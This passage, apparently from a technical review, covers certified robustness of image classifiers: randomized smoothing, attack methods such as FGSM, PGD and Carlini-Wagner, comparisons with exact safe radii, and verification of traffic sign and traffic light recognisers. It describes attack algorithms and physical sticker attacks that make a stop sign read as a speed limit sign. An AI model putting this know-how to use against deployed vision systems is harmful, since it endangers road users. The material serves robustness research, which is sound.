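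*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses this second proof to choose a different σ for each image. This is valid only if σ stays the same throughout the certified ball, so a second smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list and certifies a radius within which its choice doesn't change. The image's certified radius is the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the class. The failure probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half of α.

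### The weakness for L-infinity distances

Gaussian noise is equally strong in every direction, so the certified region is an L2 ball. Changing all n input values by ε gives an L2 distance of √n·ε, so a certified L2 radius of r guarantees an L-infinity radius of only r/√n.

For an ImageNet photograph, √n is 388, so even the unanimous vote with an L2 radius of 1.91 certifies an L-infinity radius of only about 1.25 brightness steps. Certifying the usual 8/255 would require an L2 radius of 12.2 and, with 100,000 copies, a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity radius of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. The best of the smoothed classifiers that Sun and colleagues compare has a certified accuracy of 8.8% at an L2 radius of 1.75. Interval training, which works with L-infinity balls directly, reaches 35.5% at an L-infinity radius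 of 8/255.

Cohen and colleagues offer a partial defence, which is that images at higher resolution can tolerate more noise. A 224×224 image has 16 times as many pixels as the same image at 56×56. Averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter, so the larger image can withstand a σ four times as large. Its L2 radius can then grow as fast as √n, so its L-infinity radius need not shrink, though it remains small.

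Researchers have tried other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes some of this work, along with several negative results about smoothing. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites a paper on the limitations of smoothing, "Curse of dimensionality on randomized smoothing for certifiable robustness".

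### Computing costs

Certifying one image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. Later papers, including *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), often use 10,000 copies for certification, but their networks are also larger. On a newer graphics card, Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies, and 23 seconds when they also chose σ for each image. Lipschitz networks need only one run for both the prediction and the certificate. Brau and colleagues consider the amount of computation and the merely probabilistic guarantee the two main obstacles to using smoothing in practice. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) combines several networks, which multiplies the computation again because every copy has to pass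 through each of them.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of this work with an approximation. The method runs the network once, treats most of it as linear near the image, and uses that approximation to calculate how noise would affect the scores. It then derives a simple probability distribution over the classes and draws samples from it, which takes very little time. The paper reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi.

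They describe the resulting radius as certified, but their confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the real votes. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically changes each number by a quarter of its range, and a network may be far from linear over such distances. Unless someone bounds the approximation error separately, the radius is an estimate, as with CLEVER.

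### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The certificate holds for any base network, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy images correctly. Networks trained on clean images usually don't, so Cohen and colleagues added noise during training. Their certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. At the time, no other method could certify full-size ImageNet networks. The noise reduced ordinary accuracy to 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

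Most of the progress since then has come from removing the noise before classification. Diffusion models turn noisy images into clean ones, and Carlini and colleagues showed that one can place an existing diffusion model in front of an existing classifier. The certificate still applies because the two together count as the base network. The table gives ImageNet results from Sun and colleagues as percentages, with 10,000 copies and α = 0.001. Multiscale is an earlier method that also adapts σ to the image.

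| Method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion denoising | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The result at a radius of 2.0 is zero because, with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 1.60. At radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, Sun and colleagues' dual method beats Multiscale, as they emphasise, but plain denoising with σ = 0.5 beats both. Choosing σ for each image is therefore worthwhile on ImageNet only for someone who needs both small and large radii from the same classifier.

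The same trade-off appears on CIFAR-10. Plain denoising with σ = 0.25 has an ordinary accuracy of 86.6% and a certified accuracy of 57.0% at a radius of 0.5, but 0% at 1.0. Raising σ to 1 lowers the ordinary accuracy to 48.0% and the certified accuracy at 0.5 to 32.2%, but raises the certified accuracy at 1.0 to 19.3%. The dual method has a certified accuracy of 45.3% at 0.5 and 6.7% at 2.0, compared with 4.9% at 2.0 for plain denoising with σ = 1.

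Smoothing is well ahead of Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. At a radius of 1.0, it certifies 52.4% of the images, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4% even when trained for that radius. The methods are closer on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt, using generated images, certifies 55.8% at a radius of 0.42 and smoothing certifies 57.0% at 0.5.

Denoised images differ slightly from the real images that classifiers are trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to cope with this difference and reports better certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses several guided denoising steps instead of one. On ImageNet, one version beats the method of Carlini and colleagues at high noise levels (σ = 1.5 and 2).

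Progress in training is harder to judge, because many papers measure it by the average certified radius. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods raise this average while making the classifier less robust on difficult images. They matched these gains with strategies that favour easy images, including discarding difficult ones, reweighting the training data by approximate certified radius and optimising heavily for easy ones. They recommend reporting the distribution of p across the test images instead of the average.

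### Failing rarely and being unable to fail

Random noise can also be what a classifier has to withstand in use. For example, a camera sensor adds grain to a picture, and file formats round its values. We may then want to know how often the noise changes the class, even if a deliberately chosen change of the same size certainly would.

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) bounds this probability without sampling. CROWN and similar verifiers compute a linear lower bound on the lead within a ball and check that it is positive throughout. PROVEN uses the same bound but calculates how likely it is to be positive when the input contains random noise of a known kind, either Gaussian or independent and bounded for each pixel. The true lead is never lower than the bound, so the class stays the same with at least this probability.

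A linear classifier shows how much difference this can make. Suppose it has 784 inputs with weights of equal size w, and each input changes by a random amount between −ε and ε. In the worst case the lead falls by 784·w·ε, but in 99.99% of cases it falls by less than about 60·w·ε. The radius at which the class stays the same in 99.99% of cases is therefore about 13 times the MSR. The gains were far smaller in the experiments of Weng and colleagues, where the radii exceeded those that CROWN certified by at most 79% on small networks and 33% on large ones. One reason is that the linear bounds must hold throughout the ball and become looser as it grows.

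Weng and colleagues call 99.99% a confidence level and write that the radius is "almost 100% guaranteed". This could easily be confused with the confidence level in randomized smoothing. A smoothing certificate with 99.9% confidence has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and if it is right, no change within the radius alters the class. A PROVEN radius at 99.99% allows up to one in 10,000 random changes to alter the class, and an attacker can choose one of those.

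## How safe radii compare with the distances that attacks find

An adversarial attack searches for the changes that random noise almost never hits. The distance to any adversarial example it finds is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius (MSR), but the attack alone doesn't show how much closer the nearest one is. Exact solvers have computed the MSR for small networks, where the distances found by good attacks are within a few per cent of it on average but much further above it on some images.

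### Attacks at a fixed radius and attacks that minimise distance

Some attacks take a radius ε as given and look for any adversarial example within it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from 2014, does this in a single step. It uses the gradient of the loss, a number that rises as the network's confidence in the correct class falls, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

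x′ = x + ε·sign(gradient of the loss at x).

Values below 0 then become 0, and values above 1 become 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the process in smaller steps, usually from a random starting point. If a step takes a number more than ε from its original value, PGD moves it back to exactly ε away. AutoAttack (2020) runs several attacks and counts an image as broken if any succeeds. Users don't have to tune any settings, so they are less likely to weaken it by accident.

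These attacks are well suited to estimating how many test images withstand changes of a given size, but they are less informative about a single image. If an attack succeeds at ε = 0.1, the MSR is at most 0.1, but it could be 0.02. If the attack fails, it gives no bound on the MSR.

Other attacks try to make the distance itself as small as possible. Carlini and Wagner's attack minimises

‖x − x′‖ + c·g(x′),

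where g(x′) is the amount by which a chosen wrong class trails the leading class, or zero once it leads. If the weight c is too small, the search stays close to the original without changing the class. If c is too large, it changes the class but moves further than necessary, so the program tries several values. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016), which introduced the attack, reports that it made the ImageNet network Inception-v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. That is a change of one brightness step.

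*DeepFool* (2015) presents a faster method that treats the network as linear at each step. For a linear score f with weights w, the nearest point on the boundary in L2 is

x − f(x)·w/‖w‖².

DeepFool moves to this point, using the gradient of the score as w, then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the class changes. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) is designed to change as few pixels as possible, so it first alters those that most influence the output. According to *Adversarial Examples*, DeepFool needed smaller changes than FGSM or JSMA. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), from 2021, shrinks its radius when the current image is adversarial and enlarges it otherwise.

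### A minimum-distance attack step by step

Most attacks start at the original image and move outwards. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes one, often called the Brendel and Bethge attack, that starts from an input in another class and moves inwards. For example, under the bent rule from earlier, an input (a, b) is in class A if 3a + 4b − 5 − 20·max(0, a − 4) is positive. The original input is (3, 2), and its MSR in L2 is 1.83.

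1. **Find any input in another class.** Suppose this is (6, 2), which has a score of −19.
2. **Search the line between the two inputs.** The program repeatedly halves the line, up to ten times, and keeps the half where the class changes. Here the boundary is near (4.88, 2), at a distance of 1.88.
3. **Approximate the boundary.** The program computes the gradient at this point and treats the boundary nearby as a flat surface at right angles to it.
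4. **Move along the boundary.** The program takes the step that ends closest to the original input. The step must not exceed a set length, because the flat approximation holds only nearby. It must also keep every value within its permitted range and end approximately on the boundary.
5. **Repeat steps 3 and 4** until the distance stops falling.

In this example, the search ends at (4.78, 1.58), the nearest point in class B, so the attack distance equals the MSR. If the search starts from (0, 0), it first meets the boundary at a distance of 2.55 and then moves along the boundary to (1.56, 0.08), at a distance of 2.4. This is a local minimum, since moving either way along the boundary increases the distance. The distance is a valid upper bound on the MSR, but 31% above it. DeepFool would end at the same point, because the gradient at (3, 2) leads there.

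### How close attacks come to the exact radius

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured this error on a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units and 97% accuracy. They attacked ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every image. Starting from the distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack found, they used bisection with the complete verifier Reluplex to find the targeted radius to within 0.001. They repeated the experiment on a version of the network trained on PGD adversarial examples. The averages below cover only the searches that finished.

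| Network and distance | Searches finished | Attack distance | Exact radius | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Six searches are too few to support a conclusion about L1 on the ordinary network. Including the unfinished searches lowers that network's L-infinity gap to 6.0%, but this figure is misleading because Reluplex ran out of time before it could find closer examples or rule them out.

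Some errors were much larger than the averages. In many cases the nearest adversarial example was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack had found. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, it was 21% to 47% closer, depending on the target class. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to local minima, as in the bent rule. When they first moved the image slightly towards the nearest adversarial example, gradient descent found it. Random first moves did not help much, so a user who doesn't already know where the nearest example is can't easily correct the error.

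The attack was more accurate when used to compare the two networks. In the 35 cases where the search finished for both, adversarial training raised the average exact radius from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the average attack distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. But in 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the exact radius, by an average of 12.8%.

Fixed-radius attacks err in a different way, by missing adversarial examples inside the ball. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, counted these misses on MNIST networks with 4,804 ReLUs. Each network had undergone certified training for the L-infinity radius at which they tested it, and their solver determined for all 10,000 test images whether the network misclassified any input within that radius. The table's last column gives the certified accuracy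 from an earlier, incomplete method. All accuracies are percentages.

| Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | True robust accuracy | Earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1 | 95.9 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| 0.2 | 95.8 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 | 88.6 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.4 | 73.9 | 60.8 | 51.0 | 37.5 |

PGD overestimated robust accuracy by 0.3 percentage points at a radius of 0.1 and by almost 10 points at 0.4. The certificates gave less accurate estimates than PGD at every radius, even though the networks had been trained for that kind of certificate. On small networks without such training, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified L-infinity radius was on average less than half the exact one.

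PGD missed most often when the nearest adversarial example was only just inside the ball. It succeeds only if it starts in a region from which the gradient leads to an adversarial example. Such regions tend to fill much of the ball when the MSR is far below ε, but they may be tiny when it is close to ε. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that as many adversarial examples as possible lie just within the tested radius, which would make the network look robust under PGD when it is not.

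Running several attacks and keeping the closest result reduces the error. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, combined FGSM, two iterative versions of it (including PGD), DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, the Brendel and Bethge attack and random noise. They compared the distance to the closest example with the exact L-infinity distance from a mixed-integer solver. The tests used about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and nine small networks per dataset. The attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10. The error was less than one brightness step for 80% of the MNIST results and 98% of those on CIFAR-10.

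A faster version of the attack pool was about as accurate. It took roughly 8 hours on a desktop computer, while the full study, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number, and leaving out FGSM and random noise made almost no difference.

The errors were also regular. A straight line relating attack distance to exact distance explained more than 99% of the variation on average, so Marro and Lombardi suggest using such a line to correct attack distances. The corrected distances would still be estimates, and some would exceed the MSR. The study left out cases where the solver had not found the exact distance (12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10). If attacks do worse on these cases, the true average error is larger. The networks had at most about 80,000 parameters, and none deliberately masked its gradients.

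An attack with a proven limit on its error would bound the MSR from both sides. For example, if an attack finds a distance of 0.6 that is provably at most 1.2 times the MSR, the MSR must lie between 0.5 and 0.6. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) develops an error estimate for two fast ways of approximating the L2 distance to the boundary. Its guarantees apply to images close to the boundary, so the method is less useful for the most robust images.

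### DeepGame against other attacks

DeepGame's game search also produces adversarial examples, and Wu and colleagues compared it with five other tools. They used the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, excluded those the network misclassified, and gave each tool up to ten minutes. Distances are in L0, counted in whole pixels, and all figures are averages.

| Tool | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
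|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

SafeCV is the earlier game-based tool by Wicker and colleagues, and L0-TRE is a robustness tool designed for L0 distances. DeepGame found the closest adversarial examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE found slightly closer ones in about a twentieth of the time.

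These results do not test DeepGame's guarantees, because the theorem behind those guarantees requires every input to have a grid point nearby, which is not true in L0. Rounding an input to the grid can change every number slightly, and each change adds one to the L0 distance, however small it is. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues also multiplied the A* heuristic by a constant. This leads the search to adversarial examples sooner, but the heuristic may then overestimate the remaining distance, so the search no longer gives a lower bound. They set the grid step to 1, so each move makes a pixel value as dark or as bright as possible, which is sensible when only the number of changes counts.

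The comparison may also favour DeepGame. Wu and colleagues limited Carlini and Wagner's attack to 100 iterations, so it stopped after about 17 seconds although ten minutes were available. They report no success rates in their table, and the averages cover only the adversarial examples that each tool found. DeepGame searched up to a distance of 30, so its average would have excluded any image that needed more changes.

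*AttackBench* (2024), a public benchmark for gradient-based attacks, notes that papers on new attacks each report better results than their predecessors, but under different settings and with different numbers of calls to the network. It gives every attack the same maximum number of calls and scores how close the results come to the optimum. It also uncovered programming errors that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. A large attack distance may therefore reflect a poor implementation of a good attack. For large networks, where the exact optimum is impractical to compute, a benchmark can only compare an attack with the closest adversarial examples found so far.

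### Interpreting a wide gap

The gap between a certified radius and the best attack distance does not show which of the two is far from the MSR. Suppose a verifier certifies a radius of 0.02 for an image, and the best attack distance is 0.10. If the MSR is 0.09, the certificate is loose. If it is 0.025, the attack is weak. If it is 0.05, both the certificate and the attack distance are far from the MSR.

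The most direct way to find out is to run a complete verifier at a radius between the two bounds, such as 0.05. If the verifier runs out of time, one can instead tighten each bound separately.

A second verifier can show whether the certificate is loose. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026) tested two MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units, at an L-infinity radius of 0.1. One network's certified training was based on linear programming and the other's on semidefinite programming.

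| Training | Certified by linear programming | Certified by semidefinite programming | Not broken by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite | 42% | 88% | 90% |
| Linear | 82% | 88% | 88% |

With the linear certificate alone, the first network seems much less robust than the second, and its certified accuracy is 48 percentage points below its accuracy under attack. The semidefinite certificate narrows this gap to 2 points, so nearly all of it came from the linear method. For the second network, the semidefinite certificate and the attack both give 88%, so this is its true robust accuracy.

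The better certificate takes an average of 329 minutes per image. Trying the linear method first and using the semidefinite one only where the linear one fails reduced the average to 191 minutes for the first network and 59 for the second. The gap also widens at larger radii. At 0.25, the two methods together certified 36% of the images for the first network, while PGD found no adversarial example for 48%. The 12-point difference could come from images that are safe but weren't certified, adversarial examples that PGD missed, or both, and these results can't show which.

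Changing the network slightly can also reveal a loose certificate. Tjeng and colleagues' solver often timed out on one MNIST network, so they knew only that its robust accuracy was between 69.2% and 85.6%. They then set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed, but the interval narrowed to 81.7–85.0%. The upper end barely moved, which suggests that the solver's time limit caused most of the original gap.

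One can test the attack by giving it more steps and starting points, aiming it at each wrong class in turn, or trying a different method. With no limit on distance, the attack should succeed on every image, as long as the network can return more than one class. If it fails, it isn't working properly, often because of masked gradients. A success rate that falls as the radius grows is another warning sign, because a larger ball contains every adversarial example in a smaller one.

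DeepGame's upper bound of 2.84 for the MNIST digit is probably loose, because it is nearly twice the average distance that Carlini and Wagner's attack found on the ordinary MNIST network in the CLEVER experiments. Those experiments used different images and a different network, though.

Networks with certified training can have very small gaps. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Ladner and colleagues tested in 2026 has a true robust accuracy between 35.5% and 36.8% at an L-infinity radius of 8/255. A small gap means that we know the robustness precisely, even when it is low, as it is here.

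### When to use an attack and when to use a certificate

An attack is better for showing that a network is not robust, since one adversarial example is enough. It is also often the only practical way to get a distance for a large network. According to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), exact solving takes too much computation for large networks with ordinary training. Attacks are also useful for comparing similar networks, as long as each network is attacked with the same effort and none of them masks its gradients.

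Only a certificate can support the claim that no change within a radius alters the class. A certificate matters most when attackers can adapt to the network. In 2018, researchers broke seven defences that had withstood their designers' own attacks and had been accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Adversarial training fared better. Carlini and colleagues proved that it had enlarged the safe radii of most of the images they tested, but their proof covers only those images and their small network.

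Complexity theory gives a reason why attacking a classifier differs from certifying it. An adversarial example is a short proof that a ball is unsafe. Marro and Lombardi point out that deciding whether a ball is safe is coNP-complete, and most researchers believe that such problems have no equally short proofs in general, so some safe balls may have only very long proofs of safety.

The two tools can also be used together in a deployed classifier. Marro and Lombardi propose Counter-Attack, a program that attacks every incoming image and flags it if it finds an image of another class within a distance ε. Suppose someone has altered a stop sign by less than ε so that the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. The original stop sign is within ε of the altered one, so an exact search around the altered image will find either the original or a closer image of another class. The program can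 pass flagged images to a person or to a slower, more robust classifier. It will also flag unaltered images within ε of a boundary, so it is practical only if the network is already fairly robust. An exact search for every image is too slow for large networks. If the program uses an ordinary attack instead, every image it flags still has an image of another class within ε, but it may miss some adversarial images.

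## Safe radii in traffic sign and traffic light recognition

Traffic signs suit research on safe radii because traffic law fixes the set of classes and the images are small. The consequences of an error are easy to state, so the targeted radius for each wrong class has a practical meaning. Signs also stand in public places, where anyone can put a sticker on them.

Researchers had done little to verify sign classifiers by 2023. In *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition*, Postovan and Eraşcu (2023) noted that the verifier competition VNN-COMP had no traffic sign benchmark. They knew of only one verification paper that used GTSRB, the German sign dataset, and it used parts of the dataset and networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs and no convolutional layers. Wu and colleagues, however, had also tested DeepGame on GTSRB in 2018. Postovan and Eraşcu attributed the lack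 of work to the convolutional layers that a sign classifier needs to be reasonably accurate, which add parameters.

### DeepGame on two German signs

Wu and colleagues ran DeepGame on a GTSRB image that their network classifies as "keep right". As the search went on, the upper bound from the tree search fell and the lower bound from A* rose, as they had for the MNIST digit.

The lower bound has the same weakness as before, but it is worse here. The grid error in L2 is about three times as large as for a digit, and a colour image of 48×48 pixels has 23.9 million pairs of colour values. At one minute per image, A* would take 45 years to expand an image for each pair. Until then, the search could not improve on the Lipschitz certificate at the original image.

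For their second sign, "speed limit 70", they used the competitive version of the game, which measures feature robustness, on ten features from a saliency map. Changing a single pixel in any one of the five most influential features was enough to alter the class. For the first feature, the L1 distance was about 0.79, or 201 brightness steps if the whole change is in one colour value. The L2 size of a change is never more than its L1 size, so the sign's maximum safe radius (MSR) is at most about 0.79 in both norms.

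At least one of the other features seemed to be robust, because the tree search found no adversarial example in it within the search limit. Wu and colleagues count this as a win for Player I, although the failed search doesn't prove that the feature is robust.

### Proving that part of an image does not matter

Later methods can prove this kind of claim with a verifier. Min Wu, the first author of the DeepGame paper, and two colleagues developed one such method, VeriX, in 2023 and tested it on digits and German road signs. VeriX looks for a small set of pixels such that, if they keep their values, no change to the other pixels within a given L-infinity distance ε can alter the prediction. If one of DeepGame's features lies entirely outside this set, the image's feature robustness is at least ε.

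VeriX needs many calls to an exact verifier, which limits the size of the networks it can handle. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these calls with linear bounds from CROWN. These bounds show the most that each pixel could reduce the predicted class's lead over each rival class.

Suppose the bound on the lead is 0.5 at the original image, and four pixels could reduce it by up to 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3. The first three together reduce it by at most 0.45, so all three can vary at once without changing the class. Checking pixels one at a time isn't enough, because each of the four can vary alone without changing the class, but together they could reduce the bound by 0.75, which might change it. With several rival classes, the program has to find the largest set of pixels whose combined reduction stays within the limit for every class.

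Because the bounds are loose, the fixed set still contains some irrelevant pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore test the pixels in that set individually, use attacks to identify those that must stay fixed, and can finish with an exact verifier. Their method produced smaller sets in less time than VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX, and was the first to find such sets for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

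### The Nexar traffic lights

Nexar, a company that makes dashboard cameras, published more than 18,000 images for a contest in traffic light recognition. Each image is labelled green light, red light or no traffic light. The winning network was more than 90% accurate. Wu and colleagues used DeepGame to attack it on 1,000 images of 112×112 pixels, or 37,632 colour values each.

Changing an average of 4.85 colour values altered the class, and in some images changing a single pixel was enough. One single-pixel change made the classifier label a red light green with 90% confidence, and two others made it label green lights red with 56% and 76% confidence.

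Wu and colleagues then tried to make the network classify the remaining images as green lights. They succeeded for all 500, changing an average of 3.23 values per image. Some of these images contain no traffic light, so not every success means that the network mistook a red light for a green one.

Aiming at a particular class can't make an image easier to misclassify, so the targeted attack may have needed fewer changes on average than the untargeted one because the two averages cover different images. If the untargeted search did at least as well on the targeted attack's 500 images, the other 500, which the network classified as green, needed an average of at least 6.47 changes. Creating a green light, the more dangerous error, would then take about half as many changes as removing one.

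These averages are attack distances, so they are evidence that the network is fragile, but they are not certified safe radii. An average of 4.85 changed values does not mean that any image is safe when four values change. However, if changing one pixel is enough to change an image's classification, its MSR in L0, counted in whole pixels, is exactly 1, because no smaller change is possible.

DeepGame's L0 results on traffic lights are not directly comparable with the L-infinity results on traffic signs below, because L0 ignores how much each value changes.

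### Sign classifiers with one-bit weights

Postovan and Eraşcu designed binarized networks for reading traffic signs, in which most weights and the outputs of many layers are either −1 or +1. Each binarized weight takes up one bit instead of the usual 32, so the networks suit a small computer in a car. The smallest of the three networks they submitted to VNN-COMP has 905,120 parameters and needs about 116 kilobytes, compared with 3.6 megabytes at full precision.

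They trained the networks on GTSRB and also tested two of them on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only classes that also exist in the German data (23 Belgian and 15 Chinese). Ladner and colleagues give these accuracies, in per cent:

| Input size | Parameters | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 1.78 million | 96.5 | 88.2 | 81.5 |
| 48×48 | 0.91 million | 95.3 | 87.8 | 83.9 |
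| 30×30 | 1.01 million | 81.5 | not tested | not tested |

The layers that produce outputs of −1 or +1 use the sign function, which returns −1 for negative numbers and +1 for the rest. This function is difficult for verifiers because it jumps at zero. Suppose the input to a unit can lie between −0.001 and 0.001. A ReLU's output then lies between 0 and 0.001, and the gap between the ReLU and its upper line is at most 0.0005, but a sign unit can output either −1 or +1. Shrinking the ball reduces the error from an undecided ReLU, while an undecided sign unit's output remains completely uncertain until its input can no longer cross zero.

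The jump also rules out methods that need a Lipschitz constant, including DeepGame. The sign function also hinders attacks, because it is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this by substituting a smoother function when computing the gradient, as in the reply to Goodfellow's criticism of CLEVER. If a unit's input is very close to zero, two computers that round differently may get opposite outputs from it, and later layers can amplify the difference.

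The benchmark uses three images from the GTSRB test set for each network and checks each image at L-infinity radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 brightness steps. This makes 45 checks in total, each limited to 480 seconds. In 2023, when the benchmark was new, four of the seven competing verifiers produced results on it, according to *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (2023). The table shows the results that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025 and that Ladner and colleagues report for 2026.

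| Year | Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 0 | 1 | 44 |

No verifier proved any ball safe in either year, and most of the balls are in fact unsafe. Nine of the 45 checks, one per image, use the smallest radius. In 2025 α,β-CROWN left only two of the 45 checks undecided, so it refuted at least seven of these nine. At least seven of the nine images therefore had a misclassified image within one brightness step, a change that nobody could see. However, the organisers do not say whether they left out images that the networks already misclassify. The verifier could refute all five checks for such an image without changing it.

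The drop from 43 refutations to 36 has no obvious explanation. The benchmark picks its images at random, so the 2026 images may have been harder to attack. A stricter rule for counterexamples, which since 2026 has required the input to lie exactly within the ball, does not seem to be the cause, because all 43 refutations in 2025 counted both with and without an allowance for rounding.

The large differences between verifiers on the traffic signs suggest that their attacks had trouble with sign units. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each refuted 33 checks and PyRAT refuted 31. On the traffic signs, α,β-CROWN refuted 36, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT 1. A user who ran only PyRAT would have learned almost nothing about the traffic sign networks, which are very fragile.

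### Detecting signs in a street scene

GTSRB networks receive pictures of a single sign, but a car's software first has to find the sign in a larger scene. The CCTSDB benchmark in VNN-COMP, named after a collection of Chinese street scenes with labelled signs, uses small YOLO-type networks, which locate and classify objects in one step. It consists of 39 checks on two networks with about 100,000 parameters each.

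Verifiers have completely solved the CCTSDB benchmark. In 2025 α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both proved 11 properties and refuted 28, and in 2026 Vibecheck and NNV matched them. This is probably mainly because only two input values vary in each check, so splitting the input region into small boxes is practical. In the GTSRB checks, between 2,700 and 12,288 values vary at once. The CCTSDB results therefore don't show that verifiers can certify a sign detector against changes to every pixel.

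Another VNN-COMP benchmark, not specific to signs, comes closer to this. Its network, a reduced version of the YOLOv2 detector, takes images of 52×52 pixels and proposes five boxes for each cell of a 13×13 grid. The property holds if at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence after any permitted change. This requirement is weaker than a constant class because the other boxes may report objects that are not there, and a false stop sign could also be dangerous for a car. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 61 of the 72 checks in 2025 and in 66 in 2026.

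### Stickers on real signs

An attacker on the street can change a sign but can't set individual pixels in a camera's image. The change has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, but it doesn't have to be invisible, since drivers are used to signs with stickers and graffiti.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues optimised one change over many pictures of the same sign, confined it to a few sticker-shaped areas, and penalised colours that a printer could not reproduce. The resulting black and white stickers made a classifier mistake a real stop sign for a speed limit sign in every test image taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

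Norm balls of the usual sizes do not cover these stickers, so a correct certified radius may give no guarantee against them. If stickers cover a tenth of a 48×48 image, or about 691 colour values, and change each value by half its range, the L2 distance is about 13, while the largest certified L2 radii in the earlier results are around 2. The L-infinity distance is 0.5, sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255.

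An attack that fools a classifier may not defeat a complete recognition system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale tests of such attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks from earlier research succeeded every time against particular functions of certain systems but often failed against others, so overall success rates were much lower than that research had suggested.

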